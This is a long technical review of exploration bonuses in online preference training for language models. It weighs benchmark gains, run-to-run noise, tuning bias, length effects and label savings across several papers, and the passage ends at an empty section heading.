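Under the usual KL penalty, the three versions' order on AlpacaEval 2 was the reverse of their order by held-out win rate on the same model. The $-\pi$ version scored 28.27, the $1/\pi$ version 26.10 and the arctanh version 24.90, against 25.72 for DPO. The arctanh version had the largest lead on held-out prompts but scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Under the other two penalties, all six AlpacaEval 2 differences were positive, between 0.55 and 2.25 points.

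SE-POPO and DEPO lead DPO by much more on AlpacaEval 2 than under the training oracle. SE-POPO leads by 4.02 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 0.96 under the oracle on held-out prompts, while DEPO leads by 5.42 and 1.6. One possible explanation is that the outside judge rewards something that the training oracle doesn't. Both papers also report win rates under the training oracle on the AlpacaEval prompts, so we can separate the effect of the judge from that of the prompts.

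Those win rates are above 90%, which leaves little room to improve. The Bradley-Terry formula can roughly correct for this by converting a win rate $p$ into a reward gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ over the opponent. Subtracting DPO's gap from another method's gives that method's lead in units of reward. SE-POPO's win rate of 40.12%, compared with DPO's 36.10%, corresponds to a lead of 0.17. Its win rate of 92.42%, compared with DPO's 91.30%, is a much smaller increase in percentage points but corresponds to a lead of 0.15.

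| Method | AlpacaEval prompts, benchmark's judge | AlpacaEval prompts, training oracle | Held-out training prompts, training oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| SE-POPO | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| DEPO | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

On this scale, the two judges roughly agree about the AlpacaEval prompts, and the leads are smaller on held-out prompts from the training distribution. The calculation is approximate because it treats all prompts alike. It suggests that SE-POPO's answers would beat DPO's about 54% of the time on AlpacaEval prompts and 51% on the held-out prompts. For DEPO, the figures are about 56% and 52%.

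The results on held-out prompts matter because Chen and colleagues regard the training oracle as the better judge. They argue that in real use the same people supply the training labels and judge the model, so a benchmark with a different judge offers little insight. SE-POPO has its smallest lead on the test they prefer for domain-specific models. Their introduction describes a large margin on every benchmark, but the held-out results better fit the more modest claim in their conclusion, that SE-POPO can "match and sometimes outperform" earlier methods.

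### When a new method changes several things at once

For DPO-COV and DENPO, a lead over the baseline doesn't show that the bonus works, because the bonus isn't the main difference between the two runs.

DPO-COV adds an allowance for wrong labels, optimism, and a length penalty to online DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, adding only the allowance for wrong labels raised the score from 6.58 to 7.03, while adding only optimism lowered it to 6.23 and adding only the length penalty lowered it to 6.19. Adding all three raised it to 7.87, the best score of the group. The full method gained 1.29 points, although the separate effects add up to a loss of 0.29.

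The parts may work better together, or chance may explain much of the pattern. The settings also differed, with the full method using a tenth of the optimism-only run's optimism weight and a weaker allowance for wrong labels. Chen, Li and colleagues did not report an online run with the other two parts but no optimism, so nobody can tell from these scores whether optimism helped the full method.

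Nan and colleagues compared DENPO, which makes more changes, with XPO and with INPO, the Nash method that samples only from its own current model. They trained all three from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, and ran each setting three times. On AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, XPO averaged 40.75, below INPO's 45.81.

INPO, which has no exploration bonus, beat XPO by 5.06 points. This doesn't show that XPO's bonus failed, because the two methods also differ in their losses and in how they choose training pairs. To measure the bonus's effect, the group would have needed to run XPO with the bonus weight set to zero.

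The comparison between DENPO and INPO depends heavily on the step size, which controls how far each round moves the model:

| Step size, relative to INPO's default | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | Difference | Difference on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.81 | 44.29 | −1.52 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 44.15 | 45.54 | +1.39 | +4.50 |
| 4 | 39.61 | 47.48 | +7.87 | +12.73 |
| 8 | 26.77 | 47.93 | +21.16 | +37.43 |

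At the default step size, DENPO scores lower than INPO on both benchmarks, as well as on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval 2 with a second judge. When each method uses its best setting, DENPO scores higher, by 2.12 points on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. DENPO has a large lead at the largest step size, mostly because INPO's performance collapses there.

At least five changes separate DENPO from INPO:

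- DENPO's loss includes a term that raises the likelihood of the model's own recent responses, to keep it from moving too far in one round.
- A second trained model, the explorer, supplies one of the two responses in each training pair.
- DENPO judges both responses against four others from the current model, while INPO runs a tournament among eight responses.
- DENPO trains on every prompt, while INPO discards the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences.
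- DENPO trains two models per round. In the run for which the group measured costs, this took 311 optimizer steps and 15.9 GPU-hours, compared with 109 steps and 7.2 GPU-hours for INPO.

Only the explorer is clearly a form of exploration. The likelihood term has the opposite sign to the bonuses in XPO and SELM, so a gain from it would not support lowering the likelihood of familiar responses.

INPO's collapse looks more like instability than a lack of exploration. In the theoretical example where INPO fails to explore, it stays close to its starting point, but in these experiments, INPO with the largest step size fell below the starting model on all four benchmark scores in all three runs. The likelihood term is meant to prevent such damage and could explain much of DENPO's advantage. Exploration may still contribute, because the larger step sizes mostly came with a smaller KL coefficient,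 and in theory plain INPO has the most trouble finding good responses when that coefficient is small.

The extra computation alone probably doesn't explain DENPO's lead. Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for six rounds, which used about as many GPU-hours as three rounds of DENPO, and INPO still finished with worse scores. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, DENPO scored 1.24 points higher than INPO did in its best round.

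Two further runs would show much more about exploration, one with the likelihood term but no explorer and the other with the explorer but no likelihood term. Both would need the same labelling rule and range of step sizes.

### Who ran the comparisons?

Each of the five papers promotes a newer method, so its authors have more reason to tune that method than the baselines. This could unintentionally bias the results, particularly when a new method has several versions and the headline result comes from the best one.

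This problem affects the scores of the older bonuses too, but less. Chen and colleagues had little to gain from XPO beating DPO, which makes their 2.13-point result more credible than SE-POPO's 4.02. Li and colleagues argue that the theory behind earlier bonuses is flawed, so weak scores for SELM, XPO and VPO support their case. Chen, Li and colleagues wanted to show that the three parts of DPO-COV work best together, and a poor score for optimism alone supports that claim.

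A neutral replication would come from a group with no method of its own to promote. The group would train plain DPO and each older bonus from the same code, spend equal effort on tuning each, and repeat every run. It should also run COPO with a bonus weight of zero, since a fair baseline could shrink COPO's reported gain the most. Hugging Face's training library already includes both XPO and online DPO, which would save much of the work of testing XPO.

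## Could noise, tuning or other changes explain the gains?

Noise could explain most of the gains on AlpacaEval 2, because nearly all of them come from one training run per method, and two runs of the same method can differ by more than a 2-point lead. GEB's lead on held-out prompts is harder to attribute to noise, since it held across five repeats. Tuning also favoured the bonuses, because they have a weight to adjust and plain DPO does not. There is little direct evidence that the bonuses made models explore more.

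### How much do scores vary between runs?

Two runs that differ only in random seed produce different models, because the seed changes the order of the training data and the responses that the model samples. In online training these differences can build up, since one round's responses become the next round's data. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the seed can move win rates by as much as 3 to 4 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. XPO's leads over plain DPO on those benchmarks were smaller, at 2.02 and 2.3 points, and came from a single run of each method.

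They give no standard deviation, but 1.5 points is a reasonable guess because it implies an average gap of about 3.5 points between the best and worst of five runs. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). A method only as good as DPO would therefore beat it by 2 points or more in about 17% of single-run comparisons.

Combining experiments helps only a little. XPO has three apparently independent comparisons with plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with differences of +2.02, +2.13 and −0.35. They average 1.27 points with a standard error of about 1.2, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a gain of more than 3 points. (The −0.35 comes from models that scored only 6 to 7%, where the noise is probably smaller.)

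The number of runs needed to detect a gain follows from a standard formula:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{g^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per method, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $g$ is the true gain. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With $s = 1.5$ and $g = 2$, the result is 8.8, so a group would need about nine runs of DPO and nine of the bonus method. (The formula is slightly optimistic for samples this small, and an exact calculation gives ten.)

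| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method for a 1-point gain | For a 2-point gain | For a 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 63 | 16 | 7 |

The benchmark's choice of prompts adds error that more training runs don't remove. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 28%, the standard error from this source is up to 1.6 points for each model's score. Part of this error cancels in a comparison between two models that answer the same prompts.

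Nan and colleagues ran each setting of DENPO, INPO and XPO three times, which is unusual in this literature. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.2 points. With each method at its best step size, DENPO leads INPO by 2.12 points, or 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. Its leads of 7.87 and 21.16 points at the larger step sizes are far too large to be chance, as is INPO's lead of 5.06 points over XPO. It is unclear which of the many differences between the methods caused these larger leads.

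### GEB's five repeats

Li and colleagues ran plain DPO and the three versions of GEB five times each, for both starting models and all three penalties. They measured win rates on held-out prompts with the training oracle as judge. The table gives average win rates and standard deviations under the usual KL penalty. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the bonus had no effect.

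| Method | Mistral-Instruct | p-value | Llama-3-8B after SFT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 77.49 ± 1.32 | | 72.89 ± 0.86 | |
| GEB, based on $-\pi$ | 80.60 ± 0.96 | 0.003 | 73.90 ± 1.10 | 0.145 |
| GEB, based on $1/\pi$ | 79.69 ± 1.10 | 0.021 | 74.36 ± 0.92 | 0.031 |
| GEB, based on arctanh | 79.60 ± 1.01 | 0.023 | 74.55 ± 1.02 | 0.024 |

Over all three penalties, 13 of the 18 p-values are below 0.05. Running 18 tests makes a false positive more likely than running one, and a strict correction (dividing 0.05 by 18) would require a p-value below 0.0028. None of the printed values is that low, so the individual results are only suggestive.

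The comparisons are much stronger evidence together than individually. GEB had the higher average in all 18, with a mean lead of 1.49 points. If the runs were independent, that lead has a standard error of about 0.19, even after allowing for the three versions' shared DPO baseline, so seed noise can't plausibly explain it.

The same runs give a less favourable result for average reward. Under the KL penalty, GEB's leads in average reward range from 0.0105 to 0.0188, while DPO's standard deviation is 0.0201 on Mistral and 0.0320 on Llama. None of the six leads is significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test. Li and colleagues reported p-values only for win rates.

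Li and colleagues ran the older bonuses, SELM, XPO and VPO, once each. The average rewards differed from DPO's by at most 0.0079, about a quarter of DPO's standard deviation on the same model. SELM and XPO earned higher rewards than DPO on both models, but the margins are too small to be evidence of a benefit. Their win rates ranged from 1.50 points below DPO's to 1.29 points above it, and two runs of DPO might differ by as much.

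The repeats don't cover AlpacaEval 2, so GEB's differences there under the KL penalty, −0.82 to +2.55 points, still come from single runs. The spread is probably larger on that benchmark than on the held-out prompts, where Li and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt.

### What do DEPO's margins mean?

Zhang, Tang and colleagues report a plus-or-minus figure with nearly every score in their main results, but they don't define it or say how many runs they did. It could be a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and it could measure variation across repeated training runs or only across repeated evaluations of one model.

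The printed error margins for GSM8K, between 0.36 and 0.73 points, are too small to reflect the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at 77% accuracy that choice alone gives a standard error of about 1.2 points.

How the ± margins are defined matters most for DEPO's lead on held-out prompts, where its win rate is 74.1 ± 0.53 and DPO's is 72.5 ± 0.66. If the margins are standard errors, the 1.6-point lead is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If they are standard deviations over five runs, the lead is more than four standard errors. On MT-Bench the margins are 0.36 and 0.34, each about twice the 0.16-point difference between the methods. The 5.42-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 would be significant under any of these definitions, but the baseline seems to come from another group's runs, and the margins can't account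 for any difference in setup.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that the margins understate the variation. It compares samplers, including DEPO's default, whose scores should match the main results on the AlpacaEval prompts. Instead, the average reward is −2.84 in round 2, compared with −2.18 ± 0.19 in the main results, and 0.21 in round 3, compared with 0.66 ± 0.21. If both sets of figures use the same settings, a rerun changed the score by two to three and a half times the margin.

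### Who had more chances to win?

Trying several weights for the bonus and keeping the best score gives the method several chances to get a lucky run, while plain DPO gets one. If five weights all have the same average score as DPO, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five will still beat a single DPO run by an average of 1.7 points.

For both SE-POPO and XPO, Chen and colleagues tried five first-round weights, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and chose between them by performance on AlpacaEval, a benchmark they also use to report results. The chosen weights over the three rounds were 0.1, 0.05 and 0 for SE-POPO, and 0.001, 0.0005 and 0 for XPO. XPO's 2.13-point lead in their experiment is not much larger than the 1.7 points that lucky selection alone could produce. If they compared the weights after only one round, the final score would reflect less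 of that luck.

Selection on AlpacaEval would also explain why SE-POPO's lead over DPO is larger on the AlpacaEval prompts than on held-out prompts, whichever judge scores the answers. It is also consistent with SE-POPO's lead of 1.87 points on the AlpacaEval prompts after just the first round. XPO went through the same search but led by only 0.13 points on those prompts at that stage, so selection doesn't always produce such a large early lead.

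Li and colleagues tried five weights for each version of GEB and report the best. With a standard deviation of 0.9, which is typical of their held-out win rates, picking the best of five would add about 1 point by luck. Their single-run leads average 1.51 points, so selection could account for most of that average.

A score selected because of a lucky run should fall when the same setting is run again. From the single runs to the averages of five, GEB's scores fell by 0.37 points on average, but DPO's fell by 0.35, so GEB's lead stayed at about 1.5 points. This is good evidence against selection as the main cause of the lead, provided that the repeats used the weights already chosen. Li and colleagues don't say how they set the weights for the repeats, or whether the first run counts as one of the five.

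DEPO and its baselines probably used different values of the KL coefficient β. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried three values for DEPO and used the best, 0.03, for their main results. Chen and colleagues used 0.1, and the DPO, XPO and SE-POPO scores in the DEPO paper match theirs almost exactly, so those baselines probably used 0.1 too. The table compares the methods on the AlpacaEval prompts, with the training oracle as judge.

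| Method | β | Win rate (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.1 (probably) | 91.2 | −0.02 |
| SE-POPO | 0.1 (probably) | 92.4 | 0.60 |
| DEPO | 0.1 | 92.3 | 0.59 |
| DEPO | 0.03 | 92.8 | 0.66 |

At the same β, DEPO's advantage over SE-POPO disappears. It still leads DPO by 1.1 points, but plain DPO has no score at β = 0.03, where it might also have improved. Zhang, Tang and colleagues varied β on only some of their benchmarks, so the effect of β on DEPO's 5.42-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is unknown.

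A fair test would choose the weight on a separate set of prompts, then retrain with that weight using new seeds. Plain DPO should get an equal search over its own settings, such as β and the learning rate. Xie and colleagues list XPO's weights without describing a search, so it is also unclear how much selection contributed to their 2.02-point gain.

### Longer answers and the judge's taste

Judges tend to favour longer answers, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment the models trained with a bonus wrote slightly longer ones than the model trained with plain DPO. But most of the increase in length over the starting model occurred without a bonus, since plain DPO raised the average from 1,182 to 2,257 characters.

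AlpacaEval 2's length correction should remove most of the benefit of longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues tested it with concise and verbose prompts, about a quarter of the effect of length remained. If the same proportion holds here, length would have to raise XPO's raw win rate by about 9 points to account for its 2.13-point corrected lead. That seems too much for answers only 4% longer. Length explains even less of SE-POPO's 1.89-point lead over XPO, because their answers differ by only 12 characters.

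Held-out win rates are more vulnerable to length bias because they have no length correction. XPO's lead on this measure is only 0.64 points, and a slight preference for longer answers in the reward model could account for all of it. GEB's repeated runs show that its gains are stable, but they don't rule out length bias, since a model that consistently writes longer answers would also score consistently higher with a judge biased toward length. Li and colleagues don't report answer lengths.

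Chen and colleagues suggest that SE-POPO's full bonus could reduce the problem. It compares the model's own response with the sampler's, and they expect the part based on the model's response to favour shorter responses and offset the other part. They left the model's part out of their implementation because generating fresh responses during training was too slow. They tried reweighting stored responses to imitate fresh ones, but this performed very poorly.

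The judge's other preferences could matter in the same way. Human ratings of matched pairs of answers would help, as would scores from a reward model that was not used to train the models or choose the weights.

### Does the sampler matter more than the bonus?

XPO as written draws one response in each pair from the reference model, so it differs from standard DPO in its sampler as well as its loss. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues instead drew both responses from the current model for both methods, so the sampler can't explain their 2.02-point gain.

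The choice of sampler would have mattered. Chen and colleagues tested both samplers without a bonus. After the second round, the win rates on the AlpacaEval prompts were almost equal, at 86.95% with both responses from the current model and 86.83% with one from the reference model (the mixed sampler). After the third round, the mixed sampler was 1.8 points behind. Between those rounds, its distribution of rewards hardly changed, while the distribution kept improving when both responses came from the current model, as expected from their argument about weak opponents.

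Converting the third-round win rates with the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of 0.21 between the samplers. On the same prompts, judge and scale, SE-POPO's bonus adds 0.15 and XPO's adds 0.06. In this setup, switching to the better sampler raised reward more than adding either bonus, and it requires no change to the loss.

DEPO also did better with both responses from the current model, though the evidence is weaker. Its win rates in rounds 2 and 3 were 88.6% and 92.5% with that setup, compared with 87.8% and 91.7% when one response came from the previous round's model and one from the reference model. The difference is 0.8 points in both rounds, but the default setting's round-2 score varies by 0.9 points between two parts of the paper. The mixed sampler also used an older model for the first response, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model.

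Choosing pairs from a larger pool of responses is another way to change the data without a bonus. Xie and colleagues also evaluated the final model of Dong and colleagues, who generated eight responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.33 for DPO on two random responses and 29.35 for XPO. On Arena-Hard, however, it scored 23.1, below DPO's 24.9 and XPO's 27.2. The larger pool requires generating four times as many responses, so this isn't a comparison at equal compute. Still, it shows that changing how pairs are formed can move AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than XPO's bonus did.

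### Did the bonuses make models explore?

If exploration caused the gains, the bonus should change which responses the models write and which pairs the oracle labels. GEB does shift responses towards those that the reference model rarely produces, but their probabilities could be lower just because the responses are longer. Dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens would separate the two explanations.

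Li and colleagues also count how many of the words and short word sequences in the responses are distinct, which is a common measure of variety:

| Method | Distinct words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences | Four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.89% | 27.00% | 63.49% | 84.18% |
| GEB, based on $-\pi$ | 1.92% | 26.94% | 63.23% | 84.20% |
| GEB, based on $1/\pi$ | 1.91% | 27.38% | 64.01% | 84.48% |
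| GEB, based on arctanh | 1.92% | 27.30% | 63.91% | 84.47% |

The largest difference is about half a percentage point. The $-\pi$ version was less varied than DPO on two of the four measures, yet had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score of the three under this penalty. These figures come from one run per method, so a repeat could change even their order.

Distinct sequences are a crude measure, since a model can express a new idea in common phrases or reword an old one. The measure also depends on length, because longer texts repeat themselves more. The results don't rule out exploration, but they provide almost no support for it.

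At first, DEPO appears to have broader coverage than DPO. The coverage score, which is the effective number of directions the labelled pairs spread over as a share of the 512 available, is 0.81 for DEPO and 0.73 for DPO. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also report that less of the variation lies in the ten strongest directions, 59% for DEPO compared with 69% for DPO.

The two measures contradict each other, however. In terms of $p_i$, the share of the variation in direction $i$, the effective number of directions is

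$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If ten directions hold 69% of the variation, the sum of squared shares is at least $0.69^2/10$, or 0.048, which is its value when the ten share equally. The effective number of directions is then at most 21, or 4% of 512, not the reported 73%. For DEPO the limit is 29 directions, or 6%, not the reported 81%. Changing the number of dimensions doesn't resolve the conflict, because there must be more than 50. The paper also reports that the top 50 directions hold less than all of the variation. At least one measure therefore doesn't follow its printed definition. Until that is explained, the figures are weak evidence that DEPO, XPO or SE-POPO broadened the data.

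A more useful measure would count good responses that plain DPO misses. Li and colleagues already sample 64 responses per prompt for their evaluation, so they could compare the best reward among the 64 as well as the average. If a bonus raises the best reward, the model has probably found something new, whereas a rise in only the average may just mean that it produces familiar good answers more consistently.

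The bonus could help through exploration, which changes the data collected, or by changing the loss in a way that would help on any data. An experiment could separate these effects by collecting preference pairs with and without the bonus, then training fresh copies of the same model on each set, both with and without the bonus. If exploration is responsible for the gains, the pairs collected with the bonus should also improve plain DPO. XPO's third round comes close to this test because its bonus weight was zero, but its model started from weights trained with the bonus for two rounds.

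### Does a stronger bonus give a larger gain?

As the bonus weight falls towards zero, the score should approach that of plain DPO. A bonus that is too strong should lower the score because it outweighs the preference labels. Over some range in between, more exploration should raise the score.

Li and colleagues varied the weight of the bonus and measured the ratio of the bonus term to the ordinary loss. Performance was stable when this ratio was between one in a million and one in a hundred. As expected, performance got worse above that range and returned to that of plain DPO below it.

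The stable range of bonus weights is surprisingly wide. For the $-\pi$ and $1/\pi$ versions, the gradient on a response's log-probability equals the bonus term in size. With the usual β of 0.1 and a starting loss of 0.69, that gradient would be about a seventh of DPO's initial gradient at the top of the range and about 1/72,000 of it at the bottom. The effect of a small, steady gradient can accumulate, but it is hard to see why a 10,000-fold change in its strength would make so little difference. Several runs at each weight would show whether the results are flat across the range or noise is hiding a trend.

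DEPO's results vary more with the weight. The paper expresses it in terms of $T$, the number of rounds in its theory:

| Bonus weight | Held-out win rate | Held-out average reward | AlpacaEval prompts, win rate | AlpacaEval prompts, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 72.5 | −2.36 | 91.2 | −0.02 |
| $\sqrt{T}/10$ | 72.2 | −3.89 | 90.2 | −1.06 |
| $\sqrt{T/2}$ | 73.5 | −2.33 | 91.4 | −0.57 |
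| $\sqrt{T}$ (default) | 74.1 | −1.94 | 92.8 | 0.66 |
| $2\sqrt{T}$ | 72.4 | −3.54 | 89.6 | −1.33 |

The held-out win rates look plausible. At the smallest bonus weight, the win rate is within 0.3 points of DPO's. It rises to a peak at the default weight, and doubling that weight removes the gain. The average rewards don't fit this pattern, since the held-out reward at the smallest weight is 1.53 below DPO's.

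The table's rewards also conflict with its win rates. In the paper's main results, models with held-out win rates between 72% and 74% have average rewards between −2.36 and −2.02. The smallest and largest weights in the table give win rates in that range but rewards of −3.89 and −3.54. A few extremely bad answers could lower the average reward without changing the win rate much, or the table could contain an error. Zhang, Tang and colleagues write that performance improves as the weight increases from zero, but the table has no row for zero. Running the same code with the weight set to zero would show whether the DPO baseline is comparable.

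They also varied the scale of DEPO's uncertainty radius, using 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1, and found 0.02 best on the "effective comparison ratio", a measure they don't define. They again report no result for a scale of zero, which would remove only the part of the bonus that depends on past data, DEPO's main innovation.

XPO allows a rough comparison across papers, because three groups used very different weights:

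| Experiment | First-round weight | Strength relative to DPO's initial push | AlpacaEval 2 difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.00001 | 1/5,000 | +2.02 |
| Chen, Li and colleagues (DPO-COV) | 0.005 | 1/100 | −0.35 |
| Chen and colleagues (SE-POPO) | 0.001 | 1/50 | +2.13 |

A bonus 100 times stronger produced a gain only 0.11 points larger than the original 2.02 points, and an intermediate strength produced no gain. The three experiments used different oracles, training data and methods, so they can't establish how XPO responds to the bonus's weight. But if the bonus caused the original gain, it did so at a strength where SELM's nearly identical term had almost no effect, and making it 100 times stronger added little.

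## Does explicit exploration save labels?

Choosing which responses to compare can save labels. Methods that pick comparisons by estimated uncertainty have matched simpler methods with a tenth to a half as many labels, though these large savings all come from simulated raters. A test of a cruder selection rule found no saving. The likelihood bonuses have no comparable result. XPO's own scores imply a saving of 14 to 19% over plain DPO, which is well within the noise.

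### Four budgets

A training run uses prompts, generated responses, preference judgements and computation. Papers usually compare methods using the same number of prompts, but the amounts of the other three can differ.

The standard recipe has three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. A method that draws two responses per prompt generates 120,000 responses and needs 60,000 judgements. A method that draws eight and trains on the best and worst generates 480,000 responses. If its oracle can only compare two responses at a time, finding the best and worst of eight takes ten comparisons: four to split them into winners and losers, three to find the best winner, and three to find the worst loser. Over 60,000 prompts, that makes 600,000 judgements. Both methods train on 60,000 pairs, but the second needs four times the responses and ten times the judgements.

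A reward model scores responses one at a time, so eight scores are enough to rank eight responses. Ranking many candidates therefore takes much less work with a reward model than with people.

Nan and colleagues compare XPO, INPO and DENPO and report the resources each one uses in unusual detail. The table shows their figures converted to totals for three rounds.

| | XPO | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
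| Prompts | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Generated responses | 960,000 | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Pairwise judgements | Not applicable | 600,000 | 480,000 |
| Evaluations by the reward model | 960,000 | 1,200,000 | 960,000 |
| Tokens | 300 million | 162 million | 204 million |
| GPU-hours | 37.7 | 21.5 | 47.9 |

Here, XPO draws eight responses per prompt from the current model and eight from the reference model, eight times as many as in its original experiment. INPO runs a tournament among eight responses from the current model, which takes ten comparisons per prompt. DENPO makes eight comparisons per prompt, and two of its eight responses are used to train its explorer. The method that generates the fewest tokens also uses the fewest GPU-hours, but it requires the most pairwise judgements.

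### DENPO at matched cost

Nan and colleagues argue that DENPO needs fewer judgements than INPO. After two rounds, DENPO with its largest step size had used 320,000 judgements and already scored higher than INPO did after three rounds and 600,000. That looks like a saving of 47%, but INPO gained little from its third round:

| Checkpoint | Pairwise judgements | GPU-hours (approximate) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
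|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, round 2 | 400,000 | 14 | 45.19 | 52.37 |
| INPO, round 3 | 600,000 | 22 | 45.81 | 50.83 |
| DENPO, round 2 | 320,000 | 31 | 46.92 | 53.03 |
| DENPO, round 3 | 480,000 | 48 | 47.93 | 55.10 |

DENPO uses 20% fewer judgements than INPO's second round and scores 1.73 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.66 points higher on Arena-Hard, but it uses more than twice as many GPU-hours. A developer who pays people for labels might accept that trade, but one who labels with a reward model would have little reason to.

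DENPO's lead is larger when the comparison matches GPU-hours, though the evidence is a single run. Two rounds of DENPO took 31.3 GPU-hours and scored 45.84 on AlpacaEval 2, while three rounds of XPO took 37.7 and scored 40.35. On Arena-Hard, DENPO scored 52.2 and XPO scored 42.6. The six-round INPO run is a weaker test of equal computation because its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from a best of 45.22 to 37.84. INPO might have done better with the same GPU-hours spent on more prompts per round.

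As in the main comparison, none of these runs isolates exploration.

### Did XPO's bonus replace three-quarters of the responses?

Xie and colleagues say that XPO can match DPO variants that use much more preference data. Their main evidence is the comparison with the best-and-worst-of-eight model from Dong and colleagues, which used the same prompts.

| Model | Responses generated | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
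|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, two responses | 120,000 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, two responses | 120,000 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Plain DPO, best and worst of eight | 480,000 | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

On Arena-Hard, plain DPO with two responses already beats the model with four times as many, so the bonus can't be the reason for the saving. XPO closes 46% of the gap on AlpacaEval 2 (2.02 of 4.37 points) and 53% on GSM8K, so it doesn't match the larger budget on either. The two groups also used different oracles, which may explain some of the gaps.

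A comparison within the XPO paper is more informative, because XPO and plain DPO used the same oracle and the same number of labels in each round. After two rounds and 40,000 labels, XPO scored 24.65 on AlpacaEval 2, below the 27.33 that plain DPO reached with 60,000. If XPO's score rose steadily during its third round, it passed 27.33 at about 51,000 labels. The same calculation for Arena-Hard gives about 49,000. The bonus would save 14% of the labels on AlpacaEval 2 and 19% on Arena-Hard.

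The estimated saving of about 9,000 labels is too small to trust. XPO gained 4.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 from its last 20,000 labels. At that rate, the 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues attribute to a change of seed match the gain from 13,000 to 17,000 labels.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give a theoretical reason why optimism may save few labels. They find that existing optimistic methods tend to collect comparisons that leave the most useful differences in reward uncertain. In their worst-case examples, regret grows linearly with the number of rounds for an exponentially long time. They propose directing each comparison at the reward differences that matter most for improving the model.

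### How Thompson sampling chooses a comparison

To choose informative comparisons, a method needs an estimate of what it has yet to learn, and a single reward model can't supply one. If the model predicts that response A beats response B 50% of the time, raters may be evenly split, or its training data may have contained no similar responses. More labels would help only in the second case.

An epistemic neural network separates the two cases. It takes an extra input, called an index, and each index value gives a different reward function plausible given the data. The simplest version is an ensemble, where the index selects one of several small networks. Each network starts from different random weights, and training penalizes it for moving away from them. Networks trained this way tend to predict similar rewards where there are many labels and different rewards where there are few.

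Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an ensemble of ten networks for a method called double Thompson sampling. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes 100 candidate responses to a prompt.
2. The method draws one of the ten reward networks at random and takes the response that this network scores highest.
3. It draws a network again and takes that network's favourite. If the two responses are the same, it redraws up to 30 times, then picks the second response at random.
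4. The oracle compares the two responses.
5. After 32 comparisons, all ten networks train on the stored data, and the next batch begins.

A response enters the comparison about as often as the networks score it highest. Exploration decreases without a schedule because the networks' scores converge as labels accumulate.

A second method, infomax, picks the pair whose outcome the networks disagree about most. Suppose two networks score four responses like this:

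| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Network 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 |

Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, because each is the response that one network scores highest. Infomax compares C with D, because one network gives C a 95% chance of beating D and the other gives it 5%, while their predictions for A beating B are 62% and 38%. Comparing C with D would reveal more about the reward function, but both networks rate C and D as poor, so the result wouldn't help to find the best response.

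### A tenfold saving for the reward model

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared both methods with passive sampling, which sends two ordinary responses to the rater. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the quality that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Its advantage grew with the number of labels. Infomax learned quickly at first but ended well behind, as the example would suggest. The results are averages over five seeds.

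A fourth method, Boltzmann exploration, uses a single reward model and favours responses with high predicted rewards. It was the best of the methods without uncertainty estimates, but double Thompson sampling, which uses them, did much better. For one test prompt, the two methods settled on different responses, and the simulated rater preferred the Thompson response 57.5% of the time. Boltzmann's reward model ranked the two responses wrongly and never corrected the mistake. The ensemble used for Thompson sampling also ranked them wrongly at times, but its uncertainty stayed high enough for it to recover.

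The labels came from a simulator. The group trained a reward model from the larger Gemini Pro on Anthropic's human preference data, then drew each label at random from the model's predicted probabilities. Repeating a comparison gave the same label 62% of the time on average, as expected for a typical preference of about 75 to 25. The saving therefore doesn't depend on noiseless labels.

The language model, Gemini Nano, stayed fixed throughout the experiment. For each test prompt, it generated 100 responses and the learned reward model picked one. The labels trained the reward model to pick the best of the responses Nano already generates, so the result doesn't show that exploration finds responses the starting model almost never produces. The method also requires 100 generations for each answer.

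### Savings when the language model learns too

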